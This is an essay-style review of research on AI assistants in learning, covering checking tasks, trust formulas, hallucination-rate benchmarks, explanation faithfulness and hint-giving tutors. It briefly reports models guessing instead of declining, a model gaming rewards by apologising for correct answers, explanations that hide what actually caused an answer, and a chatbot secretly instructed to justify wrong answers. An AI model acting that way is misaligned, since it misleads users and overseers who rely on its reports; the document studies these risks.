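Trattner's learners practise judging whether evidence supports a claim. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink improves performance in adults who don't exercise regularly, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The assistant correctly answers that the evidence is insufficient. If learners only have to give a verdict, they can copy the assistant's without reading about the trial.

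Learners can't copy the assistant's answer if they are instead asked which of these changes to the trial would change the verdict: testing adults who don't exercise regularly, testing younger athletes, running the trial for ten weeks instead of eight, or measuring performance by cycling instead of running. Only the first would. The assistant's verdict doesn't contain this answer, so learners have to compare the people in the trial with the people in the claim. Trattner calls the request for a verdict a copyable task and the question about changes a check-requiring one.

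In both cases, learners then read an explanation from a source other than the assistant. The explanation gives the rule that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. Months later, they might have to judge a claim that a reading app helps adults learning a second language, when the only trial was in children. Knowing the rule would help them do this, but remembering only the verdict on the sports drink would not.

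A programming teacher could use the same approach. The teacher could ask which of four changes would make the assistant's loop run past the end of the grid, instead of asking whether the loop is correct. But this works only if the assistant can't also answer the teacher's question. Trattner's assistant gives only a verdict, whereas a student with an ordinary chatbot can paste in the question and all four options. Few written exercises require a student who can do that to check the assistant's work.

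*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a model of essay writing in which, without AI, a student who cares only about the grade still learns something, because earning the grade requires research and writing. The student loses that reason to learn if a chatbot can produce an essay that earns the same grade.

### Why a warning wears off

In Trattner's model, people estimate how reliable an assistant is by combining what they have heard about it with what they have seen:

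perceived reliability = (κρ0 + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ0 is the stated reliability, which is 1 minus the stated error rate. The person has seen n answers so far, and m of them turned out to be right. The person gives the statement a weight of κ, measured in answers. If κ is 10, the statement counts as much as ten answers they have seen themselves.

Suppose people hear that the assistant is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and κ is 10. Their perceived reliability starts at 0.8. If the next 24 answers are all correct, it rises to (8 + 24) / 34, or 0.94. If only 19 of the 24 are correct, it barely changes, to (8 + 19) / 34, or 0.79.

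A warning that never comes true loses force as people see more correct answers. The warning still counts for only ten answers, so after 24 correct ones, people's own experience has more than twice its weight. If they had given the warning the weight of only two answers, they would already put the assistant's reliability at 0.98 and have little reason to keep checking. A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't even state an error rate. If people give it little weight, its effect should be small and short-lived, much as it was for the students in the life-support simulation who had only heard that the aid could fail.

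Some human evidence supports this part of the theory. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see each other again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some had read that the model was right 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of the time, and others had no figure. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80 per cent of the cases so far.

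Before people had seen the model's record, its stated accuracy explained about 6 per cent of the variation in how often they switched to its prediction, and afterwards about 1.4 per cent. As in Trattner's formula, the statement mattered less once people had seen the record, but it still mattered. However, Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, and a person can ignore a model's prediction without checking it.

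The formula also assumes that people find out whether each answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes four experiments on reasoning questions in which this feedback was crucial. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time, and the one that was always wrong 48 per cent. Trattner's theory therefore doesn't cover someone who asks a chatbot for advice and never learns whether it was good.

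Even with feedback, people can be slow to act on an assistant's errors. In the first of those experiments, an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded people 61 per cent of the time on a question they felt unsure about. Trattner's model allows for this by assuming that people check less when they have little confidence in their own judgement. If that is right, an assistant's errors will prompt the fewest checks from beginners, who most need to learn.

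### When the task already requires a check

Trattner writes the probability that a person checks as:

q = T + (1 − T)h

T is 1 for a task that requires checking and 0 for a task where the person can copy the answer. The probability that a person checks when they could have copied is h, which is lower the more reliable the assistant seems and the more effort checking takes. If T is 1, the second term is 0 and q is 1, whatever the person thinks of the assistant.

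The theory's most important prediction for design is that the assistant's errors add nothing once a task requires a check. People who have to answer the question about changing the sports-drink trial should learn as much from an assistant that is always right as from one that errs. Designers who control the task would therefore have no reason to make the assistant worse. In the Auckland programming course, for example, the theory predicts that any learning would come from students having to repair the code themselves, and that whether they thought the AI was unreliable would make no difference.

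*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses an economic model in which better AI advice helps society up to a point, after which the loss of general knowledge outweighs the gain from better decisions, so the best AI for society might be deliberately imprecise. That conclusion depends on how much people cut back their own efforts as AI improves. If Trattner is right, requiring checks could preserve those efforts without making the advice worse, at least in schools and training courses, where somebody can set the task.

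### What the simulations show

Trattner simulated people who practised on 24 claims over three weekly sessions and took a test without the assistant 90 days later. In the model, every check adds one unit of strength to the relevant rule, while an explanation read without a check adds a fraction of a unit, ε. Strength fades over time, but more slowly if the checks are spread out. Trattner ran the simulation with 1,000 sets of values for ε, the speed of forgetting and other unknown quantities.

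| Practice | Share of claims checked | Median gain on the later test | Middle 80 per cent of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyable task, assistant always right | 16% | (baseline) | |
| Copyable task, stated error rate but no errors | 40% | 2.4 points | 0.6 to 7.7 |
| Copyable task, assistant that errs | 57% | 3.6 points | 0.9 to 10.4 |
| Check-requiring task, assistant always right | 100% | 5.8 points | 1.3 to 13.9 |

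The points are percentage points of balanced accuracy, the average of people's accuracy on claims they should accept, claims they should reject and claims on which they should withhold judgement. Someone who gives the same response to every claim scores 33 per cent.

These gains follow from Trattner's assumptions and are not evidence about people. In the model, extra checks cannot cause a loss, apart from a negligible effect of forgetting, so the gains had to be positive. Their order also follows almost entirely from how often the simulated people checked. Each rule had eight practice claims. If ε is 0.1, a simulated person who checks 16 per cent of them builds up about 2 units of strength before any fading, while one who checks all of them builds up 8.

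The sizes of the gains depend on values that nobody has measured, especially ε, which is how much an explanation read without a check teaches compared with a check. If ε is 30 per cent, the median gain from a task that requires a check falls to 2.9 points. If it is 90 per cent, all the gains almost disappear. Trattner concedes that a low ε is least plausible for beginners, who learn well from worked examples.

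Errors could also do harm that the basic model leaves out. People who have seen an assistant fail might pay less attention to the explanations, even though these come from another source. When simulated people learned half as much from every explanation after the first error, the gain from an erring assistant fell from 3.6 to 1.2 points, and in about a quarter of cases it became a loss.

When the assistant was always right and the task could be done by copying, simulated people who answered more accurately during practice tended to do worse on the later test, because their accuracy came from copying. If this happens with real learners, a teacher who judges assistants by students' homework would tend to prefer the one that teaches them least.

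### Do people who check learn more?

Trattner's theory is most plausible where people have done the work themselves and later performed better. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, ran an experiment with 961 people who judged whether claims were true. Some had an AI system that gave a verdict with evidence, and others had one that led them through the evidence without a verdict. Both AI groups improved greatly while they had the system. Ten days later, judging new claims without the system, they did no better than people who had only read unrelated news. People who had searched for evidence on their own kept a large advantage.

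This fits the idea that checking builds skill, but Churina and colleagues added the group that searched alone in a second phase, so its members may already have differed from the others. The result for the group that saw evidence without a verdict counts against the idea that hiding the answer is enough. Trattner could reply that the system gathered and organised the evidence, so people did little of the work that the later test required. The experiment also didn't vary how reliable the AI was, so it can't show whether errors would have led people to do more.

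Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. They varied the cost of asking, and people asked more often when it was lower. People who put in more independent effort during that period improved more. But people still chose how hard to work, so those who were already improving may have needed less help.

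### Four rival explanations

If an experiment found that people learned more with an assistant they believed to be fallible, that alone wouldn't show that checks were responsible. The table shows what Trattner's theory and four rivals predict for a later test without the assistant. Each prediction is relative to people who did the same task with an assistant they correctly believed was always right. A warning here is a stated error rate.

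| Explanation | Warning without errors, copyable task | Warning without errors, check required | Real errors, check required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the check matters | Better | Same | Same |
| Doubt deepens processing | Better | Slightly better | Slightly better |
| Errors teach directly | Same | Same | Better |
| Explanations teach without a check | Same | Same | Same |
| People only become more suspicious | More caution | More caution | More caution |

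**Doubt deepens processing.** People who distrust an assistant may examine the evidence more thoroughly or read the explanation more closely. Of the rivals to Trattner's theory, this is the hardest to rule out, because both make the same predictions for every copyable task. A warning that still helped when everyone had to check would favour this explanation. There is little sign of deeper thinking so far. The experiments on persuasion tested the prediction that people would think harder about the arguments of an assistant that was always wrong, and so be swayed more by its true claims than by its false ones. The results showed no such benefit, and one of the two measures pointed the other way. The experiments didn't measure learning, though.

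**Errors teach directly.** On this view, people learn from the contrast between a wrong answer and its correction, so a warning that the assistant may be wrong should teach them nothing if it makes no errors. If real errors helped even when the task required a check, that would support this view, but only weakly, because errors also give learners extra practice. If the assistant's verdict on the sports drink is right, learners can take it as given and look only for the change that would overturn it. If the verdict is wrong, they first have to discover that. Research on human errors gives this view limited support, since Metcalfe and Xu's students learned less from other people's mistakes than from their own.

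**If a good explanation is enough to teach the skill without a check**, all the groups should do equally well on the later test. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) found some evidence against this in experiments where people judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat. Participants read that the simulated assistant was usually but not always right, although it never made an error. When it recommended a meal and explained why, people learned no more than when they answered alone and heard only whether they were right. They learned more when they answered alone and then read the same explanation as feedback.

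Another of their experiments, however, is harder for Trattner to explain. People first chose a meal, then saw the assistant's recommendation and explanation. If choosing a meal counts as a check, they should have learned from it, but again they learned no more than from hearing whether they were right. Trattner answers that the theory covers only explanations that come from another source and follow the learner's own response. That fits the theory's stated scope, but it suggests that how people receive an explanation may matter as well as whether they checked. Gajos and Mamykina tested people only minutes later, so these results don't show what they would have remembered after a month.

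Learners who have seen errors may only become more suspicious, rejecting more claims or withholding judgement more often without getting better at telling good evidence from bad. They would then do worse on claims they should accept. In one of Trattner's simulations, accuracy fell by 9.8 points on those claims and rose by 4.3 points on each of the other two kinds. This shift should also appear on claims that call for a rule the learners never practised, whereas learning should appear only on claims that call for practised rules.

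*Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (Islam, Akgun and Billah, 2026) describes a university course in which students deliberately used a small, error-prone language model. Among the 42 who completed all the surveys, students who had to think before consulting the model ended up trusting it less than those who could use it freely, whose trust rose over the semester. All of them used the same model, so the difference came from the instructions and not from the model's errors. Islam, Akgun and Billah didn't test skill, so we don't know whether the students who became more sceptical also became better at the work.

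### An experiment that could decide

Trattner proposes an experiment with seven groups, four of which are essential. In those four, half of the people would hear that the assistant is always right and half that it errs at a certain rate, although it would in fact always be right. Within each half, some people would give verdicts, which they could copy from the assistant, and others would answer questions that require a check. All four groups would see the same claims, evidence, verdicts and explanations, so any difference on the later test would have to come from the warning or the task. Researchers would need ethical approval to mislead people about the error rate, and would have to tell them the truth afterwards.

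Two more groups would use an assistant that actually makes mistakes, one group for each kind of task. The seventh group would test whether effort alone teaches people. Its assistant would always be right, and its task would let people copy the answer but take as long as the task that requires checking. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a model in which more effort makes people more likely to gain skill, but the model doesn't distinguish checking from other work. Trattner predicts that extra effort will teach nothing unless it goes into checking the evidence.

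The final test would come months later and meet Trattner's earlier conditions for measuring lasting learning. During practice, researchers would also have to ask people how reliable they thought the assistant was and record whether they opened the relevant evidence. If people never believed the warning, or guessed on the questions that required a check, the results would be weak evidence for or against the theory.

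The main difficulty is that Trattner predicts no difference between two of the groups, and showing that a difference is close to zero takes many people. Researchers would need about 530 people in each group to show that a warning changes scores by less than 2 points when the task requires a check, and about 2,100 to show that it changes them by less than 1 point. Even the larger experiment might be inconclusive. When Trattner simulated people who learned twice as much from each check if they doubted the assistant, the warning raised their scores by a median of only 0.9 points, because they had already practised each rule eight times. With three practice claims per rule, the difference was 2.2 points, so an experiment with less practice would be a better test.

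## Can an AI system report its own errors and reasoning, and do users learn from the report?

In Trattner's proposed experiment, learners always get a correct explanation from a source other than the assistant, which most people who use an assistant don't have. The assistant can report only the errors it detects, and its explanations come from the same system that produced the answer. Leading models differ widely in how often they decline to answer questions they can't answer correctly. Their explanations can teach people a task, especially when people need the explanation to work out the answer, but can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

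### How often models guess

An assistant can detect some of its errors with outside help. If it runs the faulty loop on a four-row grid and the program crashes, it can report the crash. Most factual questions have no such test, so the assistant has to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

AA-Omniscience, a test by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models give a wrong answer when they could have declined to answer. It has 3,000 factual questions, which models answer in their own words or decline, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. It is 0 per cent for a model that declines whenever it doesn't know the answer and 100 per cent for one that always guesses.

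In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. The rate was 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's larger model, Astra, had therefore become more likely to guess, although only one other model answered more questions correctly.

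Answering more questions correctly evidently doesn't make a model better at identifying the questions it can't answer. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than any other model (57 per cent) but guessed on 86 per cent of the rest. These figures come from an older set of questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the later ones.

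Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Together, the published scores imply roughly the following results for every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

A user of Claude Opus 5.5 would get 7 more right answers than a user of Gemini 4 Carbon, and 12 more wrong ones. About one in five of Claude Opus 5.5's answers would be wrong, compared with one in 14 of Gemini 4 Carbon's. Someone who can easily check an answer might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, but a beginner who can't would probably be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon, because when it refuses to answer, they at least know to look elsewhere.

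### Why models guess

In *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, a paper on AI feedback in language learning, Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) partly blame training. They cite OpenAI researchers who argue that training methods "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty".

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of getting a question right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns none, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, the average reward for answering with a probability p of being right is:

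p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

At 20 per cent, this comes to −0.6, so declining is better. Answering is better only if the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. A developer who wanted a more cautious model could raise the penalty.

Training a model to admit mistakes after it has answered raises a similar problem. If every admission earns a reward, the model can earn it by apologising for correct answers. A useful reward has to depend on whether there was a mistake, so someone needs a way to check. Checking is much easier for a program with tests than for an essay.

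A low hallucination rate is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. A model could get a low rate by declining every question that looks difficult, including many it would have answered correctly. The test also counts every wrong answer as a guess, but a model that has picked up a false date from its training data may give it as consistently as a true one. The engineering students in Deutsch and Oca's survey judged two wrong physics solutions that GPT-5.1 had produced in most of 100 attempts. A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it again and look for disagreement, but that would have done little to reveal these errors. A test of isolated facts also doesn't measure how often a model notices a faulty step in a long piece of work.

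### Doubt about everything

An assistant's expressions of doubt help users find errors only if it expresses doubt more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose it gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. If it sounds unsure about all of them, the user learns that some are wrong but not which. If it expresses doubt about 15 of the wrong answers and only 8 of the right ones, about two-thirds of the doubtful answers are wrong, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The user then knows which answers to check first, although the assistant still gives no warning about five of the errors.

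Li and colleagues tested the first kind of doubt in their follow-up study, where a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty had mixed effects on learning. This isn't surprising, because a learner who discards a wrong definition of the median avoids a mistake but still doesn't know what the median is. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make signals of uncertainty more credible and keep learners working on the problem after they stop using the chatbot.

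They also tried making the chatbot's replies shorter. This helped learners notice errors of logic, possibly because contradictions are easier to spot in a shorter reply, but learners did not consult other sources any more often. Shorter replies may therefore do little to help beginners catch a false definition that is consistent with the rest of the reply, since they would have to look it up. Like the first experiment, this one was quasi-experimental.

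### Does the displayed reasoning explain the answer?

Cockpit designers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens shows a display for an aircraft with two altitude targets. Air traffic control has cleared the plane to climb to 25,000 feet, but the flight computer has to keep it at 3,500 feet until it passes a certain point. The display puts a green box around 3,500 because that target currently controls the plane. A pilot who wonders why the plane has stopped climbing can see the actual reason.

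A language model's explanation has no fixed connection to its answer, because the model writes both as text. Steps it writes before the answer may influence the answer, since the model takes them into account as it continues. An explanation the user requests afterwards can't have influenced the answer. Even steps written beforehand may omit what mattered. Suppose a researcher adds to a physics question that a professor thinks the answer is B, and the model switches from A to B. If its displayed reasoning contains only a calculation leading to B, it has left out the reason for the switch.

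In several experiments described earlier, the AI's explanation didn't reflect where its answer came from. Shaw and Nave's chatbot had hidden instructions to give certain wrong answers, and it justified those answers anyway. Weijers and colleagues gave their physics tutor the correct option for every question, so it argued for an answer it hadn't worked out itself. In both cases, users saw only a plausible argument.

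An explanation that doesn't describe how an assistant reached its answer can still help a student learn, but it can mislead someone overseeing the assistant. A student who wants to understand why a loop should stop at `rows - 1` can learn from a correct explanation even if the assistant wrote it after the fact, just as a student can learn a proof from a teacher who didn't discover it. An overseer needs to know what actually caused the answer. If the assistant recommended a drug because the question mentioned a brand name, a sound medical argument for the drug would hide that from the overseer.

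Research on older forms of automation suggests that transparency can help people oversee a system. Wickens reports a review of 15 studies of automation transparency, meaning ways of helping people understand a system before or while they use it. In 12 of the studies, transparency reduced the harm to people's performance when the automation failed, and sometimes eliminated it. No study found that transparency made the harm worse.

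However, the count doesn't show how large the benefits were, and the studies examined performance during a failure, not what people learned. They also covered very different kinds of transparency. Some systems gave their confidence in a recommendation, such as 70 per cent, while others explained their reasoning or displayed the raw data so that people could check the system's work. A false explanation does less damage when users can compare it with the raw data. Wickens advises designers to keep such displays simple so that they don't add to the user's workload, as long passages of model reasoning often would.

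### Explanations without an answer

Gajos and Mamykina tested whether explanations teach people when the assistant doesn't also give the answer. In their nutrition experiments, each question about a pair of meals depended on a fact such as "avocados are a significant source of fat", and each fact came up in three questions. The first question measured what people already knew, the second came with help, and the third measured what they had learned.

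The first two experiments, described earlier, showed little benefit from a recommendation with an explanation, whether people saw it before or after making their own choice. In the third experiment, the assistant gave only the explanation. It might tell people that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates and leave them to work out which meal to choose.

Every participant answered some questions with the assistant's help, some with nothing but a message saying whether their choice was right, and some with that message and an explanation. The table shows the average share of the possible improvement that people achieved between the first question about a fact and the last:

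| What the assistant gave | With the assistant | Told only right or wrong | Explanation as feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation, before the choice | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Recommendation and explanation, after the choice | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only, before the choice | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

Someone who started with half the answers right would reach about 67 per cent after reading only explanations, compared with 57 per cent after being told only whether they were right. The third experiment had 221 participants, and repeating it with 270 new people supported the same conclusions. Participants also did better on questions that came with an explanation than on those without help, so they didn't have to give up accuracy to learn.

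Presumably, people had to think about the milk to use the explanation but could follow a recommendation without doing so. Gajos and Mamykina got the idea from research on navigation. In an experiment by Dey and colleagues, people who saw their position on a map found their way as well as people who also had arrows showing each turn, but learned more about the route.

It is harder to explain why people learned so little when they chose first and then saw a recommendation with an explanation. They had made their own attempt, and the explanation was as informative as in the other conditions. But nobody told them whether their choice was right. They could only accept or reject the recommendation, and may have done so without reading the explanation. People may also pay more attention to feedback on a finished answer than to optional advice from a computer.

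Two features of the third experiment may have helped. Green arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation, while in the other two experiments they pointed to the recommended answer, so people may simply have noticed the explanation more. The assistant was also always right. Because people had to use the explanation themselves, a false statement about milk would have led them to the wrong meal and perhaps taught them a false fact.

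People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanations than people who don't (0.39 against 0.26). The two groups did not differ reliably when they received ordinary feedback. A design that depends on people being willing to think may therefore do less for the people who need more help.

The learning may also have been short-lived, since the whole experiment usually took about six minutes. In Churina and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who had reviewed evidence without seeing a verdict had no advantage ten days later. But learning to judge evidence is harder than remembering that avocados contain fat.

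### Explaining the mistake that the user was about to make

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) found a way to teach people while still giving them a recommendation. The AI assistant predicted which wrong answer people would probably choose and explained why its suggestion was better.

One task was to choose an exercise for Natalie, a fictional 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. She isn't very active and likes indoor group activities. The assistant suggested pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and the fact that people often do it in groups. In a contrastive explanation, the assistant first said that many people would choose resistance training, then that resistance training might build more muscle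 but pilates would do more for Natalie's flexibility. This explanation left out anything the two exercises had in common.

The experiment included 628 people in five groups. All of them chose exercises for five fictional people without help, then for 14 more with whatever help their group received, and finally for another five without help. There were seven exercises to choose from. The results below are adjusted for people's scores on the first five tasks:

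| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct on the last five tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, shown afterwards | 43% |
| Contrast with a likely wrong choice | 47% |

People who saw a contrast with a likely wrong choice scored 8 percentage points higher than those who saw ordinary explanations, a difference of less than half a question out of five (p = 0.02). The two groups did about equally well while they had the assistant, so the learning did not reduce accuracy. The advantage over people who saw a random contrast was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.09), perhaps because most of the seven exercises were at least partly suitable, so it is unclear how much the benefit depends on predicting the user's mistake correctly.

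The comparison with the group without AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues removed people from the AI groups if they scored below 20 per cent or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but didn't apply this rule to the group without AI. That probably made the AI groups look better. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation avoids this problem, because the rule applied to both.

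Contrast alone can't explain why people learned. The explanations in the nutrition experiments also contained only what distinguished the two meals, and people who received them with a recommendation learned little. People in the other experiment may have learned more because the explanations named the tempting alternative, or because they had 14 tasks about the same few considerations, but these experiments can't show which.

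A contrastive explanation resembles an erroneous example with the mistake explained, such as Sam's attempt to add fractions. The mistake is one that the user might make, unlike many of an assistant's natural errors, and the assistant doesn't have to make it.

People's feelings about the assistant were a poor guide to how much they had learned. Feeling competent was unrelated to learning and, if anything, people who enjoyed the task more learned slightly less. People who made a choice and then contrasted it with the assistant's felt less competent and less free than those who saw the contrast before choosing, but the two groups learned about equally well.

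### When reasoning persuades

Better learning did not protect people from the assistant's mistakes. In four of the 14 tasks, the researchers made it recommend a wrong exercise that people were likely to find plausible. People followed these suggestions 58 per cent of the time, whether they saw an ordinary explanation or a contrast with a likely wrong choice. People with an assistant got 14 per cent of these tasks right on average, compared with 29 per cent for people working alone.

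The wrong suggestions also came with explanations, written by OpenAI's GPT-4. For the contrast, GPT-4 compared each wrong suggestion with an exercise that was usually even less suitable. Suppose the assistant recommended resistance training for Natalie and contrasted it with boxing. Everything it wrote about the two could be true, even if pilates would be the better choice. The user couldn't find the error by checking each statement and would have to notice that pilates was missing.

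Buçinca and colleagues suspected that this choice of alternatives made the errors harder to catch. They point to earlier research on fact-checking, in which people followed fewer wrong AI verdicts when they saw arguments both for and against a claim. Those explanations included reasons to reject the AI's answer, whereas the exercise assistant's explanations only supported its own suggestion.

People who had already chosen an exercise followed the wrong suggestions just as often (59 per cent). In earlier studies, people who decided first were less likely to follow wrong advice. But those studies used ordinary explanations, while this assistant told people specifically why their choice was worse than its own. The researchers suspect that this made it more persuasive. The result suggests that a system able to identify a user's misconception can also persuade the user to abandon a good answer.

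People are more likely to learn from an assistant's reasoning when they can test it and have to use it for something the assistant hasn't already done. If an assistant wrongly argues that a loop must include `rows` to avoid missing the last row, a programmer who lists the row numbers of a small grid can learn something from the explanation, but one who only reads it may believe the error more firmly than before.

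For some subjects, even that kind of test is difficult. Knight and colleagues give the example of a language learner who uses the wrong past form of a verb. The learner may not know the form, may have misunderstood the context, or may have overlooked which subject the verb belongs to. An AI tutor could correct the sentence perfectly but give the wrong reason for the mistake. The learner would then take the better sentence as proof that the explanation was right, and practise the wrong thing. The exercise experiment couldn't show this risk of learning a false lesson from a correct answer. Knight and colleagues base their argument on teaching research and a preliminary evaluation of AI models, and did not measure what happens to learners.

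## Can an assistant build skill without showing mistakes?

An accurate assistant can still leave learners most of the work by giving hints instead of answers, or by waiting to help until they have tried. In school and university trials, such tutors avoided the harm that an unrestricted chatbot did, and some raised exam scores. But these tutors can make practice slower, and most people can go back to the ordinary chatbot at any time.

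### Four ways to hold back an answer

Suppose a pupil has to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Parallel lines have the same slope, and rearranging the equation gives y = (2/3)x + 5/3, so the slope is 2/3. The new line is therefore y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), or y = (2/3)x + 13/3. But the pupil sees the 2 in front of the x and takes the slope to be 2. An ordinary chatbot would print the correct solution, and the pupil could copy it without discovering the mistake.

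If the pupil has to answer before seeing the assistant's answer, they submit y = 2x + 7. The assistant then shows y = (2/3)x + 13/3. The pupil now has a reason to find out why the slopes differ, although they could just replace their answer with the assistant's.

With graded hints, the assistant gives as little help as possible and adds more only if the pupil stays stuck. The first hint might be that parallel lines have the same slope. The second could be to get y alone on one side to find the slope, and the third could give the slope as 2/3 and leave the rest to the pupil. Someone who clicks through the hints without trying anything still gets most of the solution.

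An assistant can also ask questions instead of giving answers, which companies often call a Socratic approach. It asks where the 2 came from, then what the equation looks like with y on its own. The pupil rearranges the equation and finds the 2/3. This depends on the assistant recognising the mistake from what the pupil writes.

The last technique is to practise without AI for a while. After solving this problem with help, the pupil closes the assistant and tries to find the line through (1, 4) parallel to 3x + 2y = 6. A pupil who copied the first solution will probably get stuck. Somebody may have to make sure the pupil doesn't use AI, as Shen and Tamkin had to with their no-AI group.

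### Hints and answers in a Turkish high school

The parallel-line problem comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in grades nine to eleven, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards the pupils' grades.

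The school had already divided most pupils into classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three groups. All groups could use their notes and textbook during practice. One group also had a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 that would follow pupils' instructions, and another had a version that gave hints and refused to provide full solutions. The table shows average scores, adjusted for earlier grades and differences between teachers and graders:

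| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by almost half and lowered exam scores by about a sixth. The hint-giving version more than doubled practice scores but made no clear difference to exam scores. Its true effect was probably between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 2. It therefore prevented the harm but taught pupils no more than practising with a textbook did.

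Pupils who had used the unrestricted chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those whose version gave hints wrongly believed the hints had improved their exam results.

### Was it the hints or the accuracy?

The two versions also differed in accuracy. The hint-giving version had correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, all written by teachers. For the parallel-line problem, its instructions included what to tell a pupil who thinks the slope is 2. The unrestricted chatbot had only the problem. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports a test in which the researchers asked this chatbot for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. The chatbot was right 51 per cent of the time, used faulty reasoning in 42 per cent of its answers and made arithmetic errors in 8 per cent. Pupils who used it may therefore have done badly on the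 exam because it had taught them incorrect mathematics.

Bastani and colleagues think copying was the main problem. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?" When the chatbot reasoned badly about a practice problem, pupils did worse on that problem but not clearly worse on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although pupils who were following the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors.

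This argument is plausible but not decisive, because the researchers did not assign the errors at random. Their statistical model allows a rough comparison on problems that the unrestricted chatbot always solved correctly. On those problems, both versions raised practice scores by about 35 points. Compared with students who had no AI, students who used the unrestricted chatbot scored 3.5 points lower on the exam and those who used the hint-giving version scored 2.9 points higher, but either difference could be due to chance. A fairer test would have given both versions the correct solutions. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so repeating the experiment now would come close to that test.

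The results also give little reason to expect that an assistant's errors will make learners check its work. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and pupils still copied its answers into graded work. They had no signal of which answers were wrong, much like the statistics learners who missed most of their chatbot's errors.

It is unclear why the hints didn't improve exam scores. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pupils may have lost interest once they realised they wouldn't get answers, but the records give little support for this. Pupils sent more messages per problem to the hint-giving version than to the other, and the number grew from session to session. Perhaps the hints left pupils so little to work out themselves that a practice score of 64.5 per cent overstated what they could do alone.

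Access to answers does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, undergraduates who studied a new topic with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than those without it, and the advantage was still there a week later. They did better partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information.

### Tutors that outperformed ordinary teaching

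Some purpose-built tutors have done better than the one in Turkey. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, compared an AI tutor with Harvard physics classes in which students solve problems together and get feedback from a lecturer. Over two weeks, each of the 194 students studied one topic with the tutor and another in class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time, according to the preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*.

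That is an impressive result against a good form of teaching. The tutor was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes prepared for the class, as KQED, a public broadcaster, reports. But no group used an ordinary chatbot with the same notes, so the trial can't show how much delaying the answer contributed. The trial also covered only two lessons.

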